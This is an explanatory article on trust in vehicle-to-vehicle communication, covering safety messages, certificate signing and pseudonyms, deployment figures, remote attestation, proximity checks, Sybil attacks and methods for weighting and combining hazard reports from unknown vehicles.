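# Trust between communicating vehicles and the limits on what unverified vehicles should influence

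## What vehicles tell one another and how the messages are signed

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) is the direct radio exchange of messages between nearby vehicles. In a common example, a car is driving on a motorway with a truck behind it and a second car behind the truck. The front car brakes hard. The truck blocks the view of the rear car's driver and camera, so without radio their first sign of trouble is the truck's brake lights. With V2V, the front car broadcasts that it is braking, and the rear car can warn its driver before the truck has begun to slow. A similar hard-braking event is the worked example in *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecommunications companies.

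The two cars may never have been in radio range of each other before, and the rear car's sensors cannot confirm the report. How much the rear car should act on the report depends first on what such messages contain and what their signatures establish.

### Status messages and event messages

A safety message is a short signed broadcast of a vehicle's position, speed and heading, or of an event such as hard braking. Vehicles send status messages continuously, even when there is no event to report. The American status message is called the Basic Safety Message. RF Essentials' *V2X Communications*, an engineering reference page, gives its rate as ten a second and the size of its mandatory part as 38 bytes. (V2X, "vehicle-to-everything", also includes communication with roadside equipment.) The mandatory part contains the car's position, elevation, speed, heading, acceleration, brake status and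 size. A car at 120 km/h travels 3.3 metres between broadcasts. The signal reaches 300 to 1,000 metres without obstructions.

Europe's counterpart is the Cooperative Awareness Message, or CAM. The current specification is *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026), from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. It divides the message into containers, including a high-frequency one for values that change quickly, such as speed and heading, a low-frequency one for values that change more slowly, such as the state of the lights, and one for special vehicles such as ambulances. Cars built to the older release can still decode the new messages and use the parts they recognise.

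How often a car sends CAMs depends on how it is moving. *Cooperative Awareness Messages' Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes* (Bauder, Kubjatko and Schweiger, 2023) describes the rule. Every 100 milliseconds the car compares its present state with its last message, and it sends a new one if it has moved 4 metres, changed speed by 0.5 metres per second or turned by 4 degrees. It also sends one if a full second has passed since the last. On a straight road at a constant speed of *v* metres per second, the interval is therefore 4/*v* seconds, rounded up to the next tenth, with a maximum of one second. A car sends about three messages a second at 50 km/h and five at 100 km/h. It reaches the maximum of ten a second at a steady 144 km/h or when braking at 5 metres per second squared, so a car sends messages more often when it brakes hard, which is when the cars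 behind need them.

Bauder and colleagues then drove three production Volkswagens, a Golf 8, an ID.3 and an ID.4, for 85 to 101 kilometres each on public roads around Ingolstadt in Germany. On average, the cars sent 2.95 messages a second in town, 4.89 on rural roads and 7.26 on a motorway without a speed limit. The same driver made one trip in each car and met few other cars that were transmitting. Heavy radio traffic would lower the rates, because the standards require cars to send less often when the channel fills up.

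Event messages go out only when something has happened. The European type is the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM), which gives the kind of event, its place and time, and how long the notice stays valid. According to 5GAA, a car that brakes hard sends a DENM once its deceleration passes a set threshold and repeats it every 100 milliseconds while the condition lasts. The DENM does not give the exact deceleration, so a receiver works it out from the CAMs that arrive before and during the event. The American system has no separate event message for braking; the car sets a flag in an optional part of the Basic Safety Message.

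### Warnings, platoons and shared perception

Warning drivers is the oldest use of vehicle-to-vehicle messages and the only common one. *VS02-V2V Basic Safety*, from NCTCOG, the regional planning body for Dallas and Fort Worth, lists the American warnings: emergency brake lights, forward crash, blind spot and lane change, crossing traffic at intersections, left turns, and loss of control. Each warning goes to a human driver, who can look up and check whether the hazard is there. A false message therefore takes some of the driver's attention and perhaps makes them less willing to heed the next one.

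A platoon is a line of vehicles that keep short gaps by exchanging speed and acceleration data. A following vehicle that relies on radar alone can react only once the gap has started to close. By radio, it receives the acceleration of the vehicle ahead almost at once, and in many designs the leader's as well, so it can follow more closely at the same speed. Cooperative adaptive cruise control uses this received data, along with data from the vehicle's own sensors, to control the accelerator and brakes directly.

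Shared perception, also called collective, cooperative or collaborative perception, combines sensor data from several vehicles into one picture of the road. *Analysis of Message Generation Rules for Collective Perception* deals with the Collective Perception Message, in which a vehicle lists the objects its sensors have detected, whereas the status messages describe only the sender. In the motorway scene, the truck could report the braking car even if that car had no radio. The rear car would then depend on the truck's sensors and software for information about a third vehicle.

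### How a car signs a message and how another checks it

The European messages travel as plain Wi-Fi packets. Misell (2026) pointed out in *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, a talk on the security of the European system, that anyone with a cheap microcontroller can send and receive them. Receivers therefore need a way to tell authorised vehicles from other senders, and the standards provide a public key infrastructure for this purpose. This is a hierarchy of organisations that issue digital certificates, much like the one behind secure websites.

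It rests on key pairs. The owner of a pair keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. In outline, the European system works like this:

1. A root certificate authority signs the certificates of the authorities below it. The European Union publishes a list of the roots it accepts, and cars rely on that list to decide which certificates count.
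2. The manufacturer registers the car's radio unit with an enrolment authority, which issues a long-term credential. The car uses this credential to apply for other certificates and never broadcasts it.
3. The car generates new key pairs and asks a second authority, the authorisation authority, to certify the public keys. The enrolment authority confirms that the applicant is a registered vehicle without disclosing which one. The car receives a batch of pseudonym certificates, short-lived credentials that show a sender is an authorised vehicle without showing which one. Each contains a public key, a period of validity, a list of permissions and the authority's signature. It contains no owner's name, chassis number or number plate.
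4. To send a message *m*, the car computes a hash H(*m*), a short digital fingerprint of the content, and combines it with the private key to make a signature. It broadcasts the message and signature together with the certificate, or with a reference to a certificate it sent a moment earlier.
5. The receiving car traces the certificate back to a root it accepts. It checks that the certificate is still in date and that its permissions cover this type of message, since an ordinary car may not claim the privileges of an ambulance. Then it computes H(*m*) for itself and tests the signature with the sender's public key. If anyone has altered even one bit on the way, the two will not match. A time stamp guards against old recordings. The car discards a message that fails any of these tests.

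The enrolment authority knows the car's identity but not its pseudonyms. The authorisation authority knows the pseudonyms without knowing which car uses them, so neither authority can follow a named owner's movements on its own.

Misell describes the European scheme as an adaptation of an American design by the engineering institute IEEE, and the two still closely resemble each other. Iteris' *US*, a catalogue of message profiles, lists IEEE 1609.2 as the security standard for the Basic Safety Message. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, set up and manages Europe's central credential system. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the total cost at €6.26 million for 2017 to 2026, which is very little for a system that millions of cars depend on.

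If a message passes every check, it came from the holder of an authorised key and nobody changed it in transit, but its content can still be wrong. The authorities can also invalidate a vehicle's credentials, which is called revocation.

### Why the certificates change

A car that broadcasts its position several times a second over hundreds of metres is easy to follow. If it used the same certificate for years, anyone with a few receivers along the road could reconstruct its daily journeys, and a single sighting outside a house would link those journeys to a name. The car therefore switches to another pseudonym certificate from time to time. It changes the other identifiers in its messages at the same moment, because any that stayed the same would link the old pseudonym to the new one.

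How often a car should change its pseudonym is unsettled. Bauder and colleagues found no binding requirement in the European standards. They cite a recommendation by the Car 2 Car Communication Consortium, an industry body, to change every 800 metres or every two to six minutes. The Volkswagens they tested kept a pseudonym for 17.5 to 28.5 minutes and for 12.1 to 28.5 kilometres. Most changes came after 25 to 29 kilometres, roughly thirty times the recommended distance, so many commuters would drive all the way to work under one pseudonym. These figures come from only a few changes, because each car used five pseudonyms on its trip and the recording cut the first and last short, but they are still hard to reconcile with the recommendation.

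The more often cars change pseudonyms to protect privacy, the less they can learn about one another from experience. A receiver that has collected twenty minutes of accurate messages from a car can't link that record to the car after its pseudonym changes, so it sees the car as a new, unknown sender.

### Two radio technologies

Two families of radio compete for the same band around 5.9 GHz. One is a variant of Wi-Fi, IEEE 802.11p, which Europeans call ITS-G5 and Americans call dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). The other is cellular V2X, which comes from the mobile phone standards but includes a direct mode that lets cars communicate without a base station. Both can transmit the same kinds of message, but a radio of one family cannot decode the signals of the other, so two cars with different radios cannot exchange messages even if both have valid certificates.

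### Deployment in late 2026

Europe has the largest fleet for which good figures exist. Volkswagen began selling equipped cars there in 2019. *Information on the deployment of Cooperative ITS in Europe*, by C-Roads, a joint platform of European states, counted almost one million vehicles and 20,000 kilometres of equipped road by 2022. Toyota engineer Juan Alamo put the total at 2.5 million vehicles and about 3,000 roadside units when he spoke at a congress in Istanbul in April 2026, according to Traffic Technology Today.

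Most of these cars come from one manufacturer. *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, reports that 2.3 million Volkswagen vehicles have been produced with Car2X, the group's name for the technology, which uses the Wi-Fi type of radio. Fewer than that are transmitting, because the driver has to switch Car2X on in the car's menu. The European Union has roughly 250 million cars. If one in a hundred is equipped and they mix evenly with the rest, both cars will have the radio in about one of every ten thousand random encounters. The odds are better where Volkswagens are common, but for now a driver may get more from roadside senders than from other cars. According to Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*, Austria has roadside units along its entire motorway network, and the German motorway company has fitted more than 1,000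 roadworks trailers.

No European law yet sets common rules for how vehicles exchange and sign messages. The European Commission adopted a regulation in March 2019, but Parliament and Council objected and it never took effect. The Commission held a first workshop on new specifications in June 2025 and planned a supporting study for 2026. Meanwhile, 16 member states coordinate their services through C-Roads, which published a harmonised communication profile for Wi-Fi-based radio in September 2025. Alamo expects more pressure on manufacturers from Euro NCAP, the crash-test programme, whose 2029 protocol could lead them to fit the radios.

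The United States has mostly had trials. About 2,800 vehicles took part in one in Ann Arbor, Michigan, from 2012, and General Motors put the radio in a Cadillac model in 2017. The federal road safety agency announced a plan in 2014 to require V2V, but it never became a rule. In November 2020 the communications regulator gave more than half of the band to Wi-Fi and the rest to cellular V2X, leaving none for the earlier DSRC equipment. Even so, SAE International's standard *On-Board System Requirements for V2V Safety Communications* (2026), reissued in March, still specifies a DSRC link. In June 2024 the Department of Transportation awarded $60 million for deployments in Arizona, Texas and Utah, which it hopes will serve as national models.

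China has chosen cellular V2X. The annual report of 5GAA (2026), which promotes that technology, cites deployment in Shanghai, including newer 5G versions. The size of China's V2V fleet is much harder to establish than Europe's because counts of "connected cars" usually include every car with a mobile data link, and most of those links run to the manufacturer's servers, not to other cars.

Some production cars change speed on received data, though there is no good evidence that any of them makes an emergency stop or steers on V2V data alone. Volkswagen's system normally just shows a warning. With the optional Travel Assist and adaptive cruise control, Volkswagen says the car can also slow down, within the limits of the assistance system, for the end of a queue that is not yet visible. It says Car2X information can also help control acceleration during assisted lane changes on motorways. The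 car's own sensors can hardly have detected a queue that is out of sight, so the system must rely mostly on radio data to slow for it. Volkswagen does not specify whether one car's message is enough or whether the system waits for several senders or a roadside unit.

Emergency braking is further off. CARIAD cites a finding that partial braking triggered by V2X could prevent 80 percent of the crashes examined, but that comes from a simulation of real accidents. 5GAA's white paper adds automatic braking to an existing use case that only warned the driver, to study how much trust that step would need. The paper also notes that implementations differ and that a DENM alone is generally not enough to make a car brake to a stop.

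## What can be verified about an unknown vehicle

A car that slows for a queue it cannot yet see depends on a vehicle it has probably never met. If the signature on the warning is valid, people often call the sender verified, but the word can mean four different things:

- The sender holds valid credentials.
- Its hardware and software are unaltered.
- It is physically at the position it broadcasts.
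- What it reports is true.

A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a car's software is intact, and a car with intact software may still not be nearby. The checks also take very different amounts of time. A car has about a millisecond to test a signature. Proving that another car's software is intact takes roughly half a second in a recent prototype. Gathering evidence that the other car is nearby can take from under a minute to several minutes, and many cars pass out of range sooner than that.

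### Valid credentials and the kinds of attacker

A receiver checks the signature and certificate to establish the sender's credentials, and it has to do this quickly. If 100 cars in range each send ten messages a second, a receiver that checks every message has an average of one millisecond for each.

A valid certificate proves little about a vehicle. ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for intelligent transport systems, lists the types of certificate in use. Neither the enrolment credential nor the pseudonym certificate verifies the current state of the car's software or where the car is.

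Credentials let receivers discard any message made up by an outside attacker, who has none, but such an attacker can still listen to messages or disturb the radio channel. An attacker who controls a compromised vehicle can send false messages with that vehicle's valid credentials. Shahariar and Phillips (2025) point out in *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* that cryptography alone cannot stop these insiders. They treat trust management, which rates vehicles and their messages, as a second line of defence. It can also fail, because a vehicle with a good record may start to send false messages.

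A vehicle with a faulty sensor also sends false messages under valid credentials, though nobody intends them. *V2X Wardriving* (Schuster and Puch, 2026) reports a Volkswagen ID.4 on Germany's A99 motorway whose messages had it driving at over 580 km/h, against the traffic and between the lanes. A positioning error is a far likelier cause than an attack. Any receiver can reject a car at 580 km/h, but an attacker would choose values that look normal, so a check that catches most faulty sensors may still miss a compromised vehicle. A faulty car needs repair, whereas a compromised one may have to lose its credentials.

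### How vehicles become compromised

Small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) run a modern car's brakes, engine and gears. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026) lists the ways an attacker may reach them: over-the-air updates, workshop diagnostic tools, devices plugged into the diagnostic socket, and compromised phones. Once reached, many ECUs accept new software without proper authentication.

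In the best-known case, researchers reprogrammed a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system and could then send arbitrary messages on the car's internal network, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles (Hellemans, El Kassem et al., *SPARK*, 2025). A car altered like this can keep its V2V certificates, so it would pass a credentials check but fail a software check.

Much less is known about malicious code that passes from one vehicle to another. Dafoe and colleagues do not list radio messages from other cars among the entry routes. To spread by V2V, the code would need a flaw in the software that decodes incoming messages, and many cars would have to share that flaw. Published work on such worms consists mainly of simulations of how fast an infection would move through traffic if such a flaw existed. There is no well-documented case on the road. The risk still deserves attention in Europe,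 where most equipped cars come from one manufacturer and may well share software. False data can spread without any malicious code, since an uncompromised car may pass on a hazard report that it has wrongly accepted.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a device proves to another device what software it runs. In its basic form it has three steps:

1. The verifier sends a random number, called a challenge, so that the device cannot reuse an old answer.
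2. The device computes a hash of its software. A protected component signs the hash together with the challenge. This is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose keys the rest of the computer cannot read.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the value for the approved software.

Cars that have just met can't check each other's software by comparing measurements with approved values, because manufacturers keep the approved configurations secret and no car could store the values for every version of every model. SPARK, a system by Hellemans and colleagues, avoids this comparison. It groups a car's ECUs into branches, each under a gateway with a TPM, and the gateway checks the software of its own ECUs. The TPM lets the gateway sign only while the gateway's own software matches an approved state. A valid signature is therefore evidence that the gateway's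 software is approved, so the other car doesn't need a list of approved values.

The keys also tie each ECU to its gateway. Let the gateway's secret key be *x*₀ and the secret keys of its *n* ECUs be *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. An issuing authority certifies the branch key

*B* = *x*₀*G*₀ + *x*₁*G*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*G*ₙ,

where the *G*s are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Every unit contributes its part to a joint signature. If someone swaps an ECU or leaves it out, the signature no longer fits *B* and the check fails. The other car does not learn which vehicle it is dealing with, although an authorised tracing body can later find the faulty part.

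Hellemans and colleagues measured 228 to 340 milliseconds to produce the proof for a branch of 32 ECUs, depending on the type of ECU, and 166 milliseconds to check it. The total is 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 13 to 17 metres. A real exchange would take longer, because the measurements leave out communication and the TPM's test of the approved state, and a car with 150 ECUs has several branches. SPARK in its basic form checks software only when it starts, so it would miss an attack on a program already running. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the TPM.

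Dafoe and colleagues check software while the car is driving. Hashing everything would take too long, so a protected part of each ECU tests random samples of the stored software. Producing and checking the proof for a 200-kibibyte sample took about 72 milliseconds. If an attacker has altered 1 percent of the blocks and each check samples 50 at random, one check finds the change with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 percent, and ten checks find it with probability 99 percent. Between an infection and the next check, the ECU still counts as healthy. The results go to other computers in the same car, so sharing them with another vehicle would need a further protocol.

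Attestation evidence also ages. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle that asks a traffic light for priority, with real security hardware and a simulated road. The attested device was the roadside unit, not a vehicle, but the timing problem is similar. They require the evidence to be valid, recent enough, and available before the vehicle arrives. A decision took 423 milliseconds on average, and 95 percent took less than 559. The system renewed its evidence every two seconds. With their rule that evidence may be no older than the time left to act, the vehicle has to make its request at a distance of at least

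*d* = *v*(*Q* + *a*),

where *v* is its speed, *Q* the decision time and *a* the age of the evidence at the request. At 110 km/h, using the 559-millisecond figure, this gives 17 metres with brand-new evidence and 78 metres with evidence two seconds old. At ten seconds, the longest gap the system tolerates, it gives 323 metres.

A rear car that receives a hard-braking message does not have time to attest the front car before reacting. It would have to do so when the two cars come into range, and then rely on evidence that is some seconds old. After a pseudonym change, it would have to repeat the attestation.

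Even fresh and valid attestation does not show that a vehicle's reported position is correct. The ID.4 on the A99 would probably have passed attestation, because there is no sign that anyone had altered its software.

### Evidence that a vehicle is nearby

A certificate cannot prove where a sender is. *PoF* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that a car's own sensors cannot fully solve this problem, because radar can detect a vehicle behind the car but cannot show whether that vehicle sent the message. An attacker with valid credentials could be far away, claim to be that vehicle, and join several platoons at once.

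Veselsky, West and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Trust in Vehicle-to-Vehicle Coordination*, looked for evidence of presence that needs no network connection and no third party. In their example, a car waits to turn from a side street into a busy road while parked cars block its view. Cars on the main road could report when the way is clear, but the waiting car may have no mobile coverage and so no access to a central authority. Two cars in the same place can see the same moving objects, though, and somebody far away cannot. The method uses this in four steps:

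1. A depth camera records the scene as a cloud of about two million points, once or twice a second. Software groups the points into objects and drops everything stationary, because an attacker could find buildings and signposts on satellite images.
2. For each moving object, the software calculates the centre and adds the car's own GPS position, which gives approximate coordinates for the object.
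3. Two cars never arrive at exactly the same coordinates. Each therefore takes a common list of random map points and selects those within a fixed radius of the object. If the two estimates are close, the circles overlap and the cars select mostly the same points.
4. Each car encodes its points with an elliptic-curve calculation, so that an eavesdropper cannot work back to the object's position, and derives a 256-bit key from them. If the keys agree, both cars have seen the same scene.

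The prototype consisted of a Microsoft Kinect camera, a GPS receiver and a small Nvidia computer on a vehicle. Pairing succeeded in over 80 percent of cases when the two estimates of an object's position differed by 5 metres. Veselsky and colleagues measured a position error of 5 to 10 metres, so this result applies to the favourable end of that range. In a separate poster, they give the radius for the result as 10 metres. Two circles of that radius share 69 percent of their area when their centres are 5 metres apart, but only 39 percent at 10 metres. The second observer's position estimates were simulated, so the result does not come from two cars pairing in traffic.

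The method needs moving objects, and an empty country road may have none. A more basic limit is that Veselsky and colleagues assume a distant attacker who does not know what is happening on the road. They treat nearness as a stand-in for trust, so a compromised car in the next lane would pass. They argue that a failed pairing does little harm, since other cars will usually detect the same hazard and each car still has its own sensors.

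Other methods compare different features of the vehicles' shared surroundings. Convoy, an earlier system, compares the road bumps that two cars measure. Veselsky and colleagues put its output at about one bit a second, so a 256-bit key would take more than four minutes. Road bumps also hardly change, so an attacker could record them in advance. Xu and colleagues instead compare the strength of mobile phone signals, which varies with place and time. In tests with two vehicles in town and on faster roads, their method resisted attackers who had recorded the route or followed at a distance. It takes minutes and shows only that a car is within a certain radius.

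*Wiggle* (Dickey, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a more precise test, in which the car has to move on request. The last vehicle in a platoon sends the newcomer an encrypted series of following distances, each with a deadline, and uses its radar to check whether the newcomer reaches each one in time. At 108 km/h, with distances between 30 and 60 metres and a radar that resolves 0.3 metres, there are 51 possible distances. That gives about 6.8 million possible series of four, so a car that merely happens to be there is very unlikely to match. In simulation, the test took less than a minute and barely changed the car's speed. It also shows that the newcomer is directly behind the platoon's last vehicle, in the same lane. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) applies a related idea at the roadside. Each car adds small random movements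 to its driving, and a camera is used to find the car whose motion matches the radio address.

These tests suit a platoon, which cars join once and stay in for a while, but they are too slow for a single warning from a passing car. Dickey et al. and Xu et al. also state that a vehicle that has passed their tests can still send false messages. For example, a platoon member can be where it should be but report the wrong acceleration. Checking the content of a report is therefore a separate task. A receiver can reject an impossible speed at once, but it may have to wait for its own sensors or another vehicle to confirm a plausible one.

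### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several vehicles. On the motorway, a compromised car might send the same false braking report under five pseudonyms, and the rear car would count them as reports from five vehicles. Pseudonyms make this possible because a receiver cannot distinguish one car with five certificates from five cars.

Certificate policy limits Sybil attacks because the authority decides how many of a car's pseudonym certificates are valid at the same time. If that number is *N*, one compromised car can appear as at most *N* vehicles at once. European certificates are valid for seven days, according to Schuster and Puch. A common American arrangement is 20 certificates a week, or 1,040 a year, which is consistent with the figure of more than 1,000 preloaded keys per vehicle in lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT, 2026). A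 smaller *N* would limit the attack further, but cars would reuse the same few pseudonyms and become easier to follow.

Physical evidence can lower the number further. One car cannot make two different series of movements behind a platoon. In *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026), a roadside unit checks the path a car claims to have driven from the previous unit. The car's distance to the previous unit should grow and its distance to the next should shrink. This check catches paths that jump or double back, but a consistent path does not prove that a car was there.

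### The organisations behind the certificates

Any limit on certificates depends on the authorities that issue them. Laskov (2026), in *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard*, summarises a talk by Misell on the European system. In Misell's view, the security architecture is acceptable, but there are problems in its implementation, and the weakest link is the organisations responsible for establishing trust. According to its abstract, the talk explains how audience members can get their own root authority onto the European Union's trust list.

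A car accepts certificates from every root on its list, so its security depends on the least careful organisation. A dishonest or careless authority could give valid certificates to vehicles that do not exist, and the limit of *N* identities per car would then offer no protection. The risk depends partly on which list the root is on. Schuster and Puch describe separate levels for pilot projects, test operation and production, and Volkswagen's cars use the production level. A root on a pilot list would endanger far fewer cars than one on the production list. Misell criticises how organisations gain trust, and neither the abstract nor Laskov's summary describes an attack on road users. Still, the European Commission notes on its trust-list website that the site is in a pilot phase and that the accuracy of the data is not guaranteed.

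In *Zero Trust-based Decentralized Identity Management System for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yousseef, Satam and colleagues (2025) also object to central authorities, because attackers can steal credentials or issue false ones and because revocation is slow. They propose confirming identities with a blockchain, a shared record that several parties maintain. In their simulations it added less than 0.06 seconds of delay. It also reduced the message delivery rate by up to 7 percent in town and 29 percent on a motorway with 300 vehicles per kilometre, a large loss on a crowded road. A shared record makes it harder to change an identity secretly, but somebody still has to confirm at the start that the applicant is a real vehicle.

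### Warnings about the cryptography

In December 2026, The Record reported on unpublished discoveries about cryptography in current use ("UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat"). American officials urged a faster move to newer methods because of these discoveries, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Separate results on lattice cryptography, which appeared the same week, concern some of the planned replacements.

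V2V signatures in Europe and the United States use ECDSA P-256, an elliptic-curve method. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished discoveries affect it, so the signatures could be unsafe today, although there is no public evidence that they are. A large quantum computer would break them, as Digital North's *Your V2X stack runs on cryptography a quantum computer will break* stresses; the company sells help with replacing this cryptography. Outside attackers could then sign messages as if they were authorised vehicles. SPARK's proofs also use elliptic curves and would fail too, but a radar measurement of the car behind would still be correct.

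Replacing the signatures is difficult because the new ones are much larger. Digital North says a signature under ML-DSA, an American post-quantum standard, is about 38 times the size of the present one. That would increase it from 64 bytes to about 2,400, and the company gives the limit for an entire V2X radio frame as 1,400 bytes. Cars stay on the road for about 15 years, so many sold today may need the change during their lifetime.

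## Trust in the sender and trust in the report

Stronger signatures would keep outsiders from posing as authorised vehicles, but the rear car on the motorway would still have to decide whether to believe the braking report. It can judge the sender by its past behaviour, which researchers call entity-centric trust. It can also use data-centric trust, which judges the report by the evidence for that particular claim, such as how many vehicles make it and how close they are to the event.

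### Trust from a sender's record

*IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) describes a system of sender trust. A car that reaches a reported hazard compares the reports it has stored with what it detects there. It raises its trust in the senders that were right and lowers it more sharply for those that were wrong, especially if the event was serious. Cars send these ratings through roadside units to a central authority, which combines them into one score per vehicle and broadcasts the scores. A car can therefore use other cars' experience to judge a vehicle it has never met. *Real-time Trust-Building Schemes for Mitigating Malicious Behaviors in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Suo and Sarma, 2019) had proposed a similar division of work between vehicles and an authority.

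Serious events count for more because an attacker could otherwise build up a good record by truthfully reporting potholes and light congestion, then lie about an accident in a school zone. In simulations where up to a quarter of the vehicles were attackers, the system wrongly flagged between 0.9 and 15.5 percent of honest vehicles, depending on the attack. Attackers can also submit false ratings to discredit honest vehicles and support one another. When they did both, the system failed once they made up about a third of all vehicles.

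A central score also has to arrive in time. Shahariar and Phillips point out that a driver who waits for a server to confirm that a sender is trustworthy may pass the last junction before the traffic jam.

### Short encounters and changing pseudonyms

A car that relies on its own experience has little time to collect any. *Empirical Study of Traffic Velocity Distribution and its Effect on VANETs Connectivity* (2015) gives the time two cars stay in contact as

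*t* = 2*R*/|Δ*v*|,

where *R* is the radio range and Δ*v* the difference between their velocities. (A VANET, or vehicular ad hoc network, is a network of vehicles that communicate directly.) With a range of 300 metres, two cars that approach each other at 120 km/h have nine seconds. Two cars that travel in the same direction, one 10 km/h faster than the other, have about three and a half minutes.

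In the Ann Arbor trial, most close meetings between equipped cars were short. Wang, Ramesh and Zhao (2018), in *Clustering of Driving Encounter Scenarios Using Connected Vehicle Trajectories*, found 49,998 occasions on which two equipped cars came within 100 metres of each other. Only 2,568 of these, about one in twenty, lasted more than ten seconds. Radio contact lasts longer, since the signal reaches well beyond 100 metres, but deciding whether to trust a sender takes longer still. In simulations for Abasıkeleş-Turgut's *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), which builds on IPEK, attackers were excluded an average of 288 seconds after their first false report. The simulations assumed perfect radio reception and a central authority that every car could reach.

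A following car can check some of the status messages from the car ahead against its own radar, but hazard reports are rare, so even a long encounter may give it few chances to check one. Ten minutes of correct speed messages provide almost no evidence about whether the car ahead will report an accident truthfully.

A receiver's record of a vehicle ends when the vehicle changes its pseudonym. The *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) notes that some trust schemes work only if a receiver can link all of a vehicle's messages, which would rule out pseudonym changes. *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (2021) notes that many studies assume permanent vehicle identities. IPEK makes the same assumption.

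Escher, Sontowski and colleagues (2021), in *How well can your car be tracked*, describe the schedule for changing pseudonyms that Europe's security policy recommends. A car changes its pseudonym at the start of a trip and again after 800 to 1,500 metres. The third change comes after at least another 800 metres and a further two to six minutes of driving. The next comes after 10 to 20 kilometres, and later ones every 25 to 35 kilometres. The long intervals Bauder and colleagues recorded in their Volkswagens fit the later part of this schedule, although they look far too long compared with the 800-metre figure alone. In a simulation of Luxembourg, where the average trip took 16 minutes, 79 percent of cars changed pseudonym three times, so each of them appeared as three different senders to a receiver without other clues.

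Other clues can often link a car's old pseudonym to its new one. Status messages include the car's length and width, which never change, and Escher and colleagues found that these made linking much easier. *V-TRACE* follows a misbehaving vehicle through its pseudonym changes by the pattern of its positions over time. However, any method that lets neighbouring vehicles keep a car's record across these changes also lets a stranger follow its driver.

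Sadiah and Nakanishi (2026), in *A Distributed Anonymous Reputation System for V2X Communication*, try to keep a record of each car's reputation without tracking the car. At the start of each time interval, a car uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the nearest roadside unit that its reputation lies within a certain range, without disclosing its identity or exact score. The unit registers a temporary key for the car, rates the messages sent under that key, and updates the car's reputation certificate at the end of the interval. The roadside calculation should take about 40 milliseconds. Sadiah and Nakanishi don't specify how to rate the messages and have not tested the system in simulated traffic. The system also needs roadside units, which most roads lack.

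### How much weight one report deserves

Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues (2008), in *On Data-Centric Trust Establishment in Ephemeral Ad Hoc Networks*, took short encounters as their starting point. If two vehicles have no time for repeated interactions, a receiver has to judge the data. Their method gives each report a weight between 0 and 1:

*F* = *s* × *f* × *μ*

- *s* is the sender's security status. It is 1 for a vehicle with valid credentials and 0 for one whose credentials an authority has revoked. Values in between are possible.
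- *f* is the trust in this type of vehicle for this kind of event. A police car counts for more than a private car in an accident report, but all private cars of the same class count equally.
- *μ* is proximity, measured in hops. One hop is one radio range, so a car 400 metres from an accident is two hops away if the range is 300 metres. The value is 1 at the scene, 0.9 at one hop, 0.5 at two, 0.25 at three and 0 from four hops on.

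For an accident report from a sender in good standing, this gives:

| Reporter | *s* | *f* | *μ* | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police car at the scene | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Private car one hop away | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Roadside unit two hops away | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The roadside unit is a more trusted type of sender than the private car, but it has less weight because it is farther away. If a virus were spreading among vehicles and *s* fell to 0.2, even a private car at the scene would have a weight of only 0.1. These numbers are examples; Raya and colleagues leave the real values to the authorities.

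The formula doesn't require a history with the sender, so it works for strangers and after every pseudonym change. If a reputation system exists, its score can be another input. The formula's weak point is its reliance on proximity. A signature stops others from altering the position in a message, but a compromised vehicle can sign a false position and give its report more weight by claiming to be at the scene.

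### Three ways to combine reports

A single report may be wrong, so Raya and colleagues combine several. They compared three rules for doing this.

In weighted voting, the receiver adds up the weights of the reports that confirm the event and subtracts the weights of those that deny it. It accepts the event if the result is positive and rejects it otherwise, however narrow the margin.

Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability, here 0.5, and updates it with each report, using the weight *F* as the probability that the report is correct. A confirming report therefore multiplies the odds of the event by *F*/(1 − *F*), and a denial divides them by the same number.

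Dempster-Shafer theory keeps missing support separate from support for the opposite. A confirming report with weight *F* adds a belief of *F* in the event, and the remaining 1 − *F* counts as uncertainty. To combine reports, Dempster's rule multiplies their contributions, removes the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If all *n* reports agree, there are no contradictions to remove, and the belief is

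1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

Suppose three private cars, each one hop from an accident, report it. Each report has a weight of 0.45, so the belief that the accident happened is 1 − 0.55³ ≈ 0.83, and the remaining 0.17 is uncertainty. Raya and colleagues suggest that an application for avoiding traffic jams might act only when the belief is above 0.8. Three such reports would meet that threshold, but two would give a belief of only 0.70.

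The three rules can give very different results for the same reports:

| Reports | Weighted voting | Bayesian probability | Dempster-Shafer belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three confirm, weight 0.45 each | Yes | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Three confirm, one denies, weight 0.45 each | Yes | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Three confirm, weight 0.6 each | Yes | 0.77 | 0.94 |
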